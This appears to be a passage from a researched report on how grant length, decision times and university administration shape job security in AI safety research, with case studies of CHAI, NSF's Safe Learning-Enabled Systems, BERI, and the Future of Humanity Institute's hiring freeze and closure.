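The legal form of the money matters less than it might seem. Schmidt Sciences prefers gifts to grants because gifts need only a simple letter and usually less reporting, and it lets recipients spend them quite flexibly. But an annual gift for a project with agreed goals offers less protection in a funding gap than a gift with no end date. Schmidt Sciences asks applicants to propose work they can finish on time and considers no-cost extensions case by case.

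The multi-agent call, whose operations Schmidt Sciences manages, describes payments in much the same way, but a little more cautiously. In the trustworthy AI programme, Schmidt Sciences "anticipated" future years of funding if a project made progress, while in the multi-agent call it said it may award them. The other four funders can add their own terms, so an applicant might not know how secure her second year is until she sees the final award.

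The Future of Life Institute's postdoctoral fellowships are also subject to annual renewal. The condition appears in the institute's announcement for the 2023 round, *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, and in Research Connect's listing for the 2026 round, *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The University of California must appoint a postdoc for at least as long as her personal fellowship lasts, so the minimum length of her contract there could depend on whether a three-year fellowship with annual renewals counts as three years or one.

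### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

CHAI's history shows that a funder can commit for much longer when it sets out to build an institution. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor. A small supplement followed in 2019, and a much larger renewal in 2021.

| Award | Length | Total | Average per year |
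|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2016 | 5 years | $5,555,550 | About $1.1 million |
| Supplement, 2019 | 2 years | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Renewal, 2021 | 5 years | $11,955,246 | About $2.4 million |

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) gives the reasoning behind the first grant. The funder wanted to establish AI safety as an academic subject, and thought a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the field. It also believed that long-term support would help Russell recruit. That belief predates the grant, so it isn't evidence that the five-year term did help him recruit.

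Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The launch grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, which was 56 to 74 percent of the first-year estimate and about 16 percent of the eventual one. The renewal would have covered about a third of a $7 million budget. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50 percent chance that after two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field. To spend $2 million a year, the centre would have needed roughly $900,000 a year from other sources, unless it used up the grant faster than planned.

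Russell had other funding, but most of it was committed or soon would be. He had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. He also had $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. The Leverhulme money would last twice as long as the launch grant but came to only $150,000 a year, enough for perhaps one researcher. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for a further $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition was fierce and the result was months away.

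Open Philanthropy gave the supplement while the launch grant was still running, to fund research by graduate students and postdocs. It added $100,000 a year, about 9 percent of the launch grant's yearly average. CHAI therefore paid for some of its junior researchers' work with a two-year grant even though it also had a five-year one. Looking at only one of the two awards would give the wrong idea of how long CHAI's funding lasted.

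Open Philanthropy intended the renewal to expand research and student training, and mentioned the value of a multi-year commitment. The renewal more than doubled average yearly funding. Most of the increase may have paid for growth, in which case it created new jobs without making existing ones last longer.

CHAI's five-year grant dates from 2021, but its money won't necessarily run out in 2026. A group may start spending some time after the funder makes an award, and a no-cost extension can move the end date. The terms can also change while a grant is running, as when Open Philanthropy updated the amount of this one in April 2024. CHAI may also have newer grants from the same funder or others. The funding condition in its 2026 advert is weak evidence that its money is short, because universities attach such conditions to soft-money posts even when a group has years of money left.

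Open Philanthropy also made awards to individual laboratories at Berkeley. These included a $775,000 gift to the InterACT Laboratory, led by Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original co-investigators, and $2,587,634 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing. The computing grant was worth about $860,000 a year, more than eight times the yearly value of the median US grant, but it could free up money for salaries only if the laboratory had planned to pay for the computing itself. The size of a laboratory's grants therefore doesn't reliably show how many people it can employ, or for how long.

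### Grant duration and the length of a funding relationship

The length of a single grant can greatly understate how long a funder supports a group. Open Philanthropy's two main awards to CHAI, for example, lasted five years each and together provided ten years of funding.

Renewals can make short grants last longer, on average, than a single long one. If a funder makes two-year grants and renews each with a 70 percent chance, a group receives an average of 3.3 grants, or nearly seven years of support. That is more than a group would get from one five-year grant with no renewal, but it comes with a 30 percent chance of losing the money after two years and a 51 percent chance of losing it within four. The five-year grant is certain to last until the end of year five.

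The difference is greater for someone deciding whether to take a job. If the first funder announces renewals only when a grant ends, a group on two-year grants has, at a random moment, an average of one year of guaranteed money left. A group partway through a five-year grant has an average of two and a half years left. A PI can hire more confidently in the second group, even though the first will probably exist for longer. The gap would narrow if the first funder decided on each renewal a year before the old grant ended. The group would then always have at least a year's warning before its money ran out, and would usually have at least a year of guaranteed money.

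A long record of support also offers some reassurance, because a postdoc has more reason to expect a renewal in a group that has won four in a row than in a new group. But she can't use past renewals to show a landlord or an immigration office that her job will continue, and the university usually won't write them into her contract.

Funders' websites rarely provide everything a researcher would need to judge her prospects. Open Philanthropy's CHAI pages give the totals and lengths of grants, but no payment schedules or breakdown of spending on staff. The Schmidt Sciences call gives a limit of three years, but only the separate list of questions and answers mentions that the money comes one year at a time. New awards are also easier to count than failed applications for renewal, which could make funding relationships look more durable than they are.

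Staff on a long grant can still have short contracts. A group could offer a one-year post, like CHAI's for research scientists, in the first year of a five-year grant as well as the last. If the PI prefers short contracts, or has divided the money among more people than it can support for the full term, a longer grant would do little for the researcher's job security unless the funder also required longer appointments. Of the programmes in the table, only the fellowships fund a named person, and even the postdoctoral fellowship comes up for renewal every year.

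## What timing records show about the wait from application to first salary

A group that wins a long grant may still wait most of a year before it can pay a new employee from it. The wait has four stages: the funder's decision, the signed agreement, the opening of the project account, and the hire. Funders publish target decision times, and a few also publish the actual times. The other three stages are less well documented, and much of the evidence is general advice from agencies and the recollections of staff.

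If a funder decides three months late and moves the grant's start date to match, a postdoc's job starts three months late but can last as long as planned. But if the university takes three months to open an account after the start date, the job becomes three months shorter unless the funder extends the grant.

### From application to decision

Philanthropic funders tend to promise quick answers. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call described earlier, asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks and invited strong applicants to send research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, it expected to need only these documents and a short video call, while larger grants required more discussion. It hoped to decide faster on some requests for computing and other research expenses. The short first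 step saves most unsuccessful applicants from writing a full proposal, and a PI who is rejected after two weeks can still apply elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy's times were targets, and it may not always have met them. Muehlhauser has said that some grantees are waiting because nobody is free to look at their renewals, which suggests that the funder, now Coefficient Giving, is sometimes slower. Late renewals are particularly hard on staff, because people already employed depend on the money.

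The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, set similar targets for its Challenge Fund. The fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute shortlists expressions of interest within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then typically spend two weeks developing a full application with an AISI researcher, and AISI decides within four weeks of receiving it.

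Government research councils usually take longer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tries to tell applicants within six months whether it has declined their proposal or recommended it for funding. It publishes the average time this takes across all its programmes in its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) gives applicants some of the NIH's most detailed advice on timing. Outside experts score each application, and an advisory council then reviews it. NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council* puts the council's review about five months after the due date for applications that qualify for a faster procedure and about seven months after for the rest. This advice covers the R01, the grant that much of the evidence on funding gaps comes from, though few AI safety groups would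 apply to NIAID.

| Funder | Measured from | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | Application | About 2 months to a decision | Target |
| AISI Challenge Fund | Expression of interest | 8–10 weeks to a decision | Sum of three targets |
| NSF, fiscal 2021 to 2024 | Complete proposal | 5.6–5.9 months to a decision | Measured averages |
| NSF, fiscal 2025 | Complete proposal | 6.5 months to a decision | Measured average |
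| NSF, fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Complete proposal | 6 months to a decision | Target |
| NIAID | Due date | 5 or 7 months to council review | Typical timetable |

The NSF's average wait for a decision rose by about 19 days between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The average covers rejections as well as awards and can hide long waits for some applicants. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biological societies, reports that the NSF has also adopted a target of giving 75 percent of applicants a decision within six months, which would still allow one in four to wait longer.

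The NSF's average includes only proposals it has already decided on, so a growing backlog may not show up until later. This matters in 2026 because the agency has been making awards unusually slowly. Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) counts about 8,650 awards in 2025, the fewest since 1985. By June, the pace for 2026 looked most like that of 1973, when the NSF made about 1,700 awards all year. The agency makes many awards late in its budget year, so it may have caught up over the summer, but Grant Witness thought this would take an unprecedented surge. A PI who applied this year can't safely assume she will hear within six months.

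### From decision to usable account

A group can't start spending money as soon as it receives a favourable decision. After NSF programme staff recommend a proposal, the agency's grants officers still have to issue the award, and a university that hires before then takes the risk itself. Open Philanthropy required legal checks before it paid any grant under its 2025 call, but set no target for completing them. AISI aims to hold a first project meeting within two weeks of signing a grant agreement, but gives no target for the time between its decision and the signature. A group therefore can't calculate when its project will begin, even if it receives every answer on schedule.

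NIAID says in *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date* that a project usually starts 10 to 12 months after the application, but that it can take up to 20. For example, an R01 renewal submitted in June 2024 could start by April 2025 if it scored well and met no administrative obstacle. The usual wait is three to five months longer than the seven-month timetable for a full council review.

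A second page, NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates*, gives 8 to 20 months as the typical time from due date to award for applicants who succeed at the first attempt. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) explains that this range ends when the money arrives. The range excludes the time unsuccessful applicants spend revising and reapplying. NIAID also warns that it isn't regularly updating parts of its website during a government restructuring, so these figures may be out of date.

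A university can shorten the wait by letting a group spend money before the award arrives. NIH rules allow this for up to 90 days before a new or renewed grant starts. If the award is smaller than expected or never comes, the university bears the cost. Early spending comes out of the same budget, so it lets a salary start sooner but doesn't fund more months of it. A group could use it to keep a postdoc through a short delay if its university accepted the risk.

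The wait can continue after the university has accepted the money. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024) is a post with excerpts from the final report on the institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024. Carrick Flynn, an administrator there, invented a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get a small grant into the institute's account in the Faculty of Philosophy after both the funder and the university had approved it. Flynn confirmed the number in a comment on the post.

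At five minutes each, 308 emails take about 26 hours. The count doesn't show how long the group waited. The exchange would have lasted about six weeks at ten emails per working day, or about seven months at two per day. This kind of paperwork probably depends little on the size of a grant, so it is a heavier burden on small ones. A PI who covers her staff's salaries with several small grants may have to go through it several times.

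FHI had unusually poor relations with its faculty, so its experience may not be typical even of Oxford. Sean_o_h, a commenter who had worked there, wrote that the faculty was not the only source of the administrative load and that the institute could have fixed some of the problems early. But a faster funder could not have shortened this delay, because the funder had already finished its part.

### When the university pays first

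AISI pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, so the university has to pay salaries before it receives the money for them. Each payment also depends on reports of progress against agreed milestones. In exceptional cases AISI may make one payment in advance.

Suppose a postdoc costs £70,000 a year to employ and AISI pays for each month's work a month after it ends. The university would be owed up to two months' costs, or about £11,700. For a group that spent £200,000 evenly over a year, it would be owed up to about £33,300. A large university can easily lend this much, but a small non-profit may not be able to.

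Payment in arrears is riskier for a group that falls behind. If a postdoc leaves and the project misses a milestone, AISI may delay a payment while the remaining staff still need their salaries. A group that has yet to hire anyone faces a similar risk, since it can't make much progress towards its milestones. The fund therefore suits groups whose staff are already in post, as the AI Safety Fund's one-year grants did, and a PI who needs to recruit would benefit from agreeing late dates for the first milestones.

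### From account to hire

University groups seldom publish how long they take to fill a post. The NSF reports that its own hiring took an average of 123 days, or about four months, in fiscal 2025. A federal agency recruits differently from a university laboratory, so this is only rough evidence that the six months in the calendar above is plausible. Hiring might take much less time if the PI already has a candidate in mind, or longer if the candidate needs a visa or has to finish a doctorate.

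Hiring time limits how much a fast decision can shorten the wait. Suppose the grant agreement and account setup together take two months and hiring takes six. If the decision takes two months, a new postdoc starts ten months after the application. If it takes 6.5 months, the NSF's recent average, she starts after 14.5 months. The faster decision takes less than a third of the time but shortens the wait by only 31 percent. If the money is for someone the group already employs, no hiring is needed and the wait falls by 53 percent, from 8.5 months to four. Fast decisions therefore help existing staff more than new hires, so slow handling of renewals is particularly harmful.

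A PI can save time by advertising a job before the money arrives and making the offer conditional on the award. But good candidates may not wait for a conditional job, and some universities don't allow such adverts. Schmidt Sciences is willing to pay several years of salary in advance where a university requires it, but this removes the obstacle only after it has chosen the project.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

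The NSF's main programme for AI safety combined its slower procedures with fairly long grants. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for research on systems that contain machine learning and on ways to show that they are safe. Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Good Ventures, were partners, and Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million of the programme's planned $20 million.

The smaller grants provided up to $800,000 over up to three years, and the larger ones up to $1.5 million over up to four years. Both could last longer than a typical project under Open Philanthropy's own 2025 call. Some of the same philanthropic money could therefore pay for longer jobs when it went through a federal agency, though applicants probably waited longer for it.

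The NSF also planned to make standard grants, for which it normally commits the whole amount at the start. A postdoc on a three-year grant of this kind had better prospects than one on a three-year Schmidt Sciences award that depends on annual payments. That protection is weaker now because federal agencies have terminated some research grants early since 2025.

| Date | Event | Months after first deadline |
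|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2023 | NSF publishes the call | −3 |
| 26 May 2023 | First deadline | 0 |
| 30 September 2023 | Budget year for the first awards ends | 4 |
| 16 January 2024 | Second and last deadline | 8 |
| 30 September 2024 | Budget year for the second awards ends | 16 |
| 30 September 2026 | A three-year grant that began on 1 October 2023 ends | 40 |

The NSF planned to award half the programme's money in fiscal 2023, so keeping to that plan meant making the first awards within about four months of the May deadline. The second group of applicants could have waited more than eight months under the same plan. These are upper limits based on the planned budget, and individual projects may have started later than their awards.

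NSF announced 11 projects from the first round, worth $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison would work on detecting data unlike a system's training data, and a Harvard group would seek mathematical assurances about generative AI. Several other projects dealt with robots, vehicles or power systems. Given the limits on each type of grant, at least three of the 11 must have been of the larger type.

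Six of the projects involved more than one institution. Each university has to set up its own account and recruit its own staff, so one partner may be ready months before another. The partners also have to share the money. The average award of about $990,000, split equally among three universities over three years, would give each about $110,000 a year, less than the $120,000 cost assumed earlier for one postdoc. A partner might pay for a doctoral student or part of a postdoc and find the rest of the money elsewhere.

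A PI who missed the May 2023 deadline had to wait almost eight months for the next one. The decision could take another eight and a half months, and with six months for hiring, her postdoc might have started about 22 months after the missed deadline. The NSF's measure of decision time would have included only the eight and a half months between application and decision. While its 2025 call was open, Open Philanthropy considered applications as they arrived, so applicants did not have to wait for the next deadline.

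The programme covered only fiscal 2023 and 2024, and NSF now lists it as archived. A three-year grant from the first round that began on 1 October 2023 would have ended a week ago, unless the group had obtained an extension. Its PI could apply to a general NSF programme or another funder, but could not seek a second grant from the original programme. A four-year grant with the same start date would run for another year. The programme gave groups more time than most AI safety calls do, but a postdoc who joined one of those groups still had no reason to expect it to renew the grant.

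### Hiring through an outside charity

Some groups avoid the slowest parts of university administration by having another organisation hire and buy for them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity independent of the University of California, does this for groups working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. BERI says it mainly helps with tasks that are difficult or impossible through a university's own administration. A donor can give BERI money for work with a particular group, and BERI then pays a contractor, employs an assistant or buys what the group needs. Because BERI holds the money and signs the contracts, the group doesn't need a new university account or the university's approval for each post.

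BERI's work with CHAI, the Berkeley centre, began with support staff and later included researchers. BERI (2017) asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to pay for its core team and hire staff to assist the centre, and Open Philanthropy recommended that amount. The funder had the impression that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already provided web development and help with events, and expected it might later hire software developers and research engineers.

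Open Philanthropy later gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for the collaboration, after professors and students suggested that engineers could help CHAI make more progress. Open Philanthropy said BERI could hire them "temporarily or permanently", but the grant was a single sum. A further $705,000 over two years included only one year of support for the machine learning researchers BERI employed, according to Open Philanthropy. CHAI was in the middle of its first five-year grant at the time, so people working on the same research could have very different amounts of secure funding.

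At the start of 2024, BERI had two full-time core staff and worked with 37 university groups. By April 2026, it reported more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries. This growth in demand suggests that many groups find university administration an obstacle, though some may value BERI's advice or money as much as its speed.

BERI's own survey gives some idea of how much time it saves. In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people it had worked with, and 28 replied. They estimated that without BERI, 35 percent of the projects it had helped would not have happened, and another 54 percent would have taken longer or required more of their effort. They thought BERI had made only about 1 percent slower or more difficult.

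These figures probably overstate how much BERI helped. Fewer than half of those asked replied, satisfied users may have been more likely to reply, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without the help. The survey also combines delay with extra effort, so it doesn't show how many weeks BERI saved. Even so, like the FHI account, the replies suggest that administration can delay projects that already have money. One person complained of losing access to BERI after leaving an organisation, which shows that the help depended on belonging to an eligible group.

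Jobs with BERI can be less secure than jobs at a university. In April 2026 it advertised for a research assistant to support a robotics safety laboratory at Princeton, working ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour. The first term was six months, half as long as the shortest university posts described earlier, with a "strong expectation" of an extension if fundraising succeeded. At those rates the whole term would pay $9,100 to $13,000. This is one part-time support post, and BERI may offer better terms to full-time engineers.

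A researcher employed by BERI to work with CHAI is also not a University of California employee, so the union contract would not cover her. Any similar protection would have to come from BERI's own contract or from the law. However, BERI can keep her employed when the university has no suitable post, and it could in principle move her to another of its collaborations. If a donor gave the money for one group only, BERI would need other funds to move her. Hiring through BERI is a good way to start a job quickly, but it may not help the job last.

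### Speed and predictability

A funder's answer helps a postdoc already in the group only if it comes before she accepts another job. In the 36-month calendar at the start, she begins work after six months and starts looking for her next post after 21. The PI has to apply for new money well before then to be able to promise her an extension in time, and how early depends on the funder.

| Wait for new money | Latest point to apply | Time the postdoc has worked by then |
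|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Open Philanthropy's target for a decision) | After 19 months | 13 months |
| 6.5 months (NSF's 2025 average for a decision) | After 14.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 12 months (top of NIAID's usual range to project start) | After 9 months | 3 months |
| 20 months (NIAID's longest wait to project start) | After 1 month | She has not started |

The first two rows are optimistic because the funder and the university still have to sign an agreement after the decision. A PI with a fast funder can apply with over a year of the postdoc's results, while one with a slow funder has to rely on her earlier work or on results that don't yet exist. Slow decisions therefore favour projects that produce something early, and could discourage basic research even if grants were long. A five-year grant would give the same group two more years to produce results before it had to apply.

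Predictability can matter more than average speed. Suppose one funder always takes six months, while another takes two months half the time and eight months otherwise. The second is faster on average, at five months. But if a PI applies six months before her money runs out and wins the grant, she has no gap with the first funder and an even chance of a two-month gap with the second. To be equally safe with the second, she would have to apply eight months ahead, and would lose the benefit of its faster average.

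The NIH is slow but has three regular review cycles a year, so a PI knows well in advance when she can apply. The money can still arrive late. Tham and colleagues found a gap of more than 30 days in over a fifth of the R01 grants that the NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. Open Philanthropy promised much faster decisions in its 2025 call, but the call was open for only a few months, and a PI whose grant ended a year later could not have counted on another.

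A PI can combine slow and fast funders by seeking a long federal grant for her core staff and keeping a fast philanthropic funder in reserve. If the NSF rejects her proposal eight months before her money ends, a two-month decision from the reserve funder would still leave six months to sign an agreement and open an account. But the postdoc in the calendar starts looking for work nine months before her contract ends, so she might leave even if the reserve funder pays for her post. An early promise of bridge funding from the university would give the postdoc a better reason to stay.

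## What happened to groups that lost funding or permission to hire

Bridge funding can save a postdoc's job only if the university is willing to keep employing her. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), one of the first university groups to work on AI safety, still had a large grant when the faculty it belonged to stopped it from hiring in 2020. The university closed FHI in 2024. Other groups kept their university's support but lost funding when a donor went bankrupt or a government agency cancelled a grant.

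| Case | Money | Permission to hire | Decision to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford, 2020–2024 | Much of its largest grant unspent, but new fundraising frozen | Frozen, with occasional exceptions | The university's |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford, 2025 | No public evidence that it ran out | No public evidence of a freeze | No public reason |
| FTX Future Fund grantees, 2022 | Promised grants lost, some past gifts returned | Not the cause | Left to each group |
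| US groups with cancelled federal grants, since 2025 | Lost, and in some cases restored by a court | Some universities also froze hiring | Left to each group or university |

### FHI's first decade

FHI began in 2005 with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin, provided through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, wrote the final report that Pablo excerpted in the post mentioned above. By his account, the Martin School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or around £200,000 a year, and in the early years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom.

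Early on, FHI changed what it studied to suit its funders. Its first major project was a European Union study of human enhancement, and Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". One member complained online that FHI had too little unrestricted money and no guarantee of future funding, so it had to chase academic grants. The complaint was partly an appeal to donors, so its author had a reason to stress the problem, but Sandberg describes the same pressure years later, when FHI was no longer raising money.

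The insurer Amlin then paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on whether shared catastrophe models put the whole insurance industry at risk. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed it to another Oxford institute.

Some long projects were possible on short-term funding. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller published in 2014. FHI also hired two technical AI safety researchers, in 2011 and 2012. As director, however, Bostrom could decide to spend five years on a book, while a researcher on a two-year contract would have taken a much bigger risk by doing the same.

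### A large grant that depended on hiring

In 2017, Open Philanthropy became the most important funder of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its first large grant was for general support, and Open Philanthropy (2017) expected FHI to use it mainly to build up reserves and hire staff. FHI welcomed the reserves because they would make it less dependent on large academic grants and let it hire more flexibly.

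| Open Philanthropy award | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | £1,620,452 | Reserves and new hires |
| July 2018 | Up to £13,428,434 over three years | Research on AI, biological threats and long-term strategy |
| May 2020 | £1,298,023 | Hiring research scholars |
| 2021 | $3,121,861 | Research scholars programmes |

The 2018 award, described in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, was worth up to £4.5 million a year, about as much as FHI's main sources had provided in total from 2005 to 2016. The institute grew to around 40 staff and started a two-year programme for young researchers, called research scholars. It also built a team on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage the technology.

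Open Philanthropy committed only $12,250,810 of the grant (roughly £9 million to £10 million) and made the rest conditional on successful hiring. FHI could therefore lose money as well as staff if the faculty processed appointments too slowly. According to Sandberg, a large part of the grant went unspent, first because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then because it froze hiring.

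It is unclear how much money FHI had left. One commenter on Pablo's post inferred that it had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020. That looks too high for this grant alone, because Open Philanthropy had committed about that much in total and FHI had been spending it for two years. Even so, Sandberg's account makes it unlikely that a lack of money caused the freeze.

### The hiring freeze

FHI's hiring freeze began in late 2020 and covered both staff and research scholars, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter of a book for which the journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017, before the large grant.

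Short contracts probably made the freeze more damaging, because a group that depends on constant recruitment can shrink very quickly when its host stops approving appointments, however much money it has. Suppose a group has 40 people on two-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, cannot hire anyone new, and extends 30 percent of contracts as they end. After two years, 12 people remain. With five-year contracts, only 16 contracts would have ended in that time, and about 29 people would remain.

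FHI also declined because its AI governance programme, by then its largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The team's staff lost their connection to Oxford, but their new employer could hire. The research scholars programme stayed and could not recruit freely, although Open Philanthropy had given it £1.3 million only months before the freeze. Open Philanthropy also lists a $3.1 million grant for research scholars under 2021. It may have agreed to that grant before the freeze, but it was clearly still interested in funding junior researchers at FHI.

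The freeze also covered fundraising, so FHI would eventually have faced a sharp drop in funding. The 2018 award was for three years, and unspent money could only delay when FHI needed more. Jan Kulveit, who led a project forecasting Covid-19, told Ough that a philanthropic funder had offered money to expand it. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen.

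The remaining staff had more to do. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Carrick Flynn, the administrator who counted the 308 emails, commented on Pablo's post that such sacrifices had harmed people's health, families and careers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts as Sean_o_h, said the habit of praising overwork instead of fixing its causes had contributed to his departure years before the freeze. Longer grants would not have solved this problem, but hiring more administrators earlier might have.

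### Why Oxford closed FHI

In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of the Future of Humanity Institute's remaining staff, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March from an IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer.

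Oxford gave little explanation for closing FHI. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had done so before deciding to close the institute. Bostrom told Ough that the university said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Neither explanation included a shortage of money.

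Former staff disagree about who was responsible. Flynn wrote under Pablo's post that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, thought the largest cause was probably Bostrom's poor management of the relationship. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the research scholars programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, he said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but said it set the institute back by about a year after it reached the faculty.

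These accounts can all be partly right. Sandberg calls the final years a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, but he also says FHI put too little effort into university politics and made serious communication mistakes. FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

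In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university also told him the email had nothing to do with the closure. Some former staff think the affair damaged FHI's reputation, but it cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier.

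To save the institute, FHI's leaders considered appointing a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. Staff were reluctant to leave because they valued their Oxford affiliation. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine version of the chapter, reports that Bostrom later said he should have closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020. The governance team's survival suggests that FHI could have survived independently, but that team left early, with a clear subject and much of its staff intact. The rest of FHI would have had a harder time after three years of departures.

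### Did short contracts help FHI?

Over its 19 years, FHI usually hired people for two or three years at a time. Sandberg defends this practice with the argument for trial periods discussed earlier. He considers it practically impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so he thinks FHI could take a chance on someone unusual only if their contract had an end date. He estimates that FHI offered extensions to "maybe about 30%" of the people it hired.

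If each extension matched the first contract, new researchers with two-year contracts would stay 2.6 years on average, and those with three-year contracts 3.9 years. Some of the other 70 percent were on programmes meant to last two years, some probably wanted to leave, and the freeze may have prevented some extensions, so they were not necessarily poor hires. The 30 percent figure is also a recollection, and Sandberg gives no count of contracts.

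Sandberg thinks short contracts also attracted people who loved the work and deterred careerists. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell objected in a comment on Pablo's post. He accepted short contracts for untested junior researchers, but pointed out that they exclude mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would never give up a tenured job for one. These academics may care about the work just as much but be unable to accept the risk. Sandberg estimates that the new job would have about a 70 percent chance of ending within three years.

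Short contracts also gave FHI less freedom in hiring than they are supposed to. Sandberg complains that the faculty made it almost impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines or anyone without a conventional academic background. The institute could take a risk on someone only if an appointment panel agreed. It therefore had many of the drawbacks of short contracts, including constant recruitment, without the full benefit.

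Sandberg joined in January 2006 and was still there at the end, as were the philosopher Toby Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler. Their long service did not protect them when the faculty decided to end the remaining contracts. Some may have had a claim to permanent status under the four-year rule, but they could still have been made redundant.

Many former staff stayed in the same field. Drexler still works on AI governance, and Sandberg joined a new research centre in Stockholm. Ord moved first to the Oxford Martin School, according to the magazine article, and then to Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford. But these are well-known researchers, so their careers are weak evidence of how administrators or first-time postdocs fared.

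Sandberg's main lesson about money is that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than "big funding". FHI's history supports the part about restrictions quite well. It did insurance research when an insurer was paying and chose its subjects more freely once it had general support. The evidence on length is weaker, because even the largest grant lasted three years and FHI never found out what ten secure years would do. The size of that grant did little to protect FHI once the faculty controlled whether the money could be spent. A group negotiating a large award might do well to ask its university to commit in writing to approving the budgeted posts before the funder announces the money.

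### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. It studied how to do the most good, and most of its staff were philosophers, economists and psychologists. Before it closed, Ough cited it in his chapter as a similar institute that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. He thought other academics found GPI easier to understand than FHI.

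Some of the Global Priorities Institute's work was on AI safety. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher there, studied how to design AI agents that would not resist being switched off. He proposed giving an agent preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so that it has no reason to hasten or delay its own shutdown. The institute lists two of his papers on the problem from 2024 and two from 2025, the year it closed. One of the 2025 papers is an experiment with several co-authors.

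GPI has given no public reason for closing. On its farewell page, it says only that interested researchers will continue many of its lines of work. Open Philanthropy had repeatedly supported GPI's running costs. It recommended a £2,065,000 grant following one from August 2022, and later, after support in February 2023, recommended two more grants totalling £2,395,000. These grants don't show how much money GPI had left in 2025, or whether Open Philanthropy would have given more. FHI's history also doesn't show that the faculty forced GPI to close. GPI may have run out of money, lost the university's support or decided its work was done, and outsiders have no good basis for choosing between these explanations.

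One part of GPI, a programme for economists who had not yet started a doctorate, was temporary by design. GPI lists 14 places where participants went next, including MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics, but does not say how many people took part, so the success rate is unknown. A fixed-term job does much less harm when it leads to an obvious next step, and these researchers had a clearer path than a postdoc whose next job depends on a grant that nobody has yet won.

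### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

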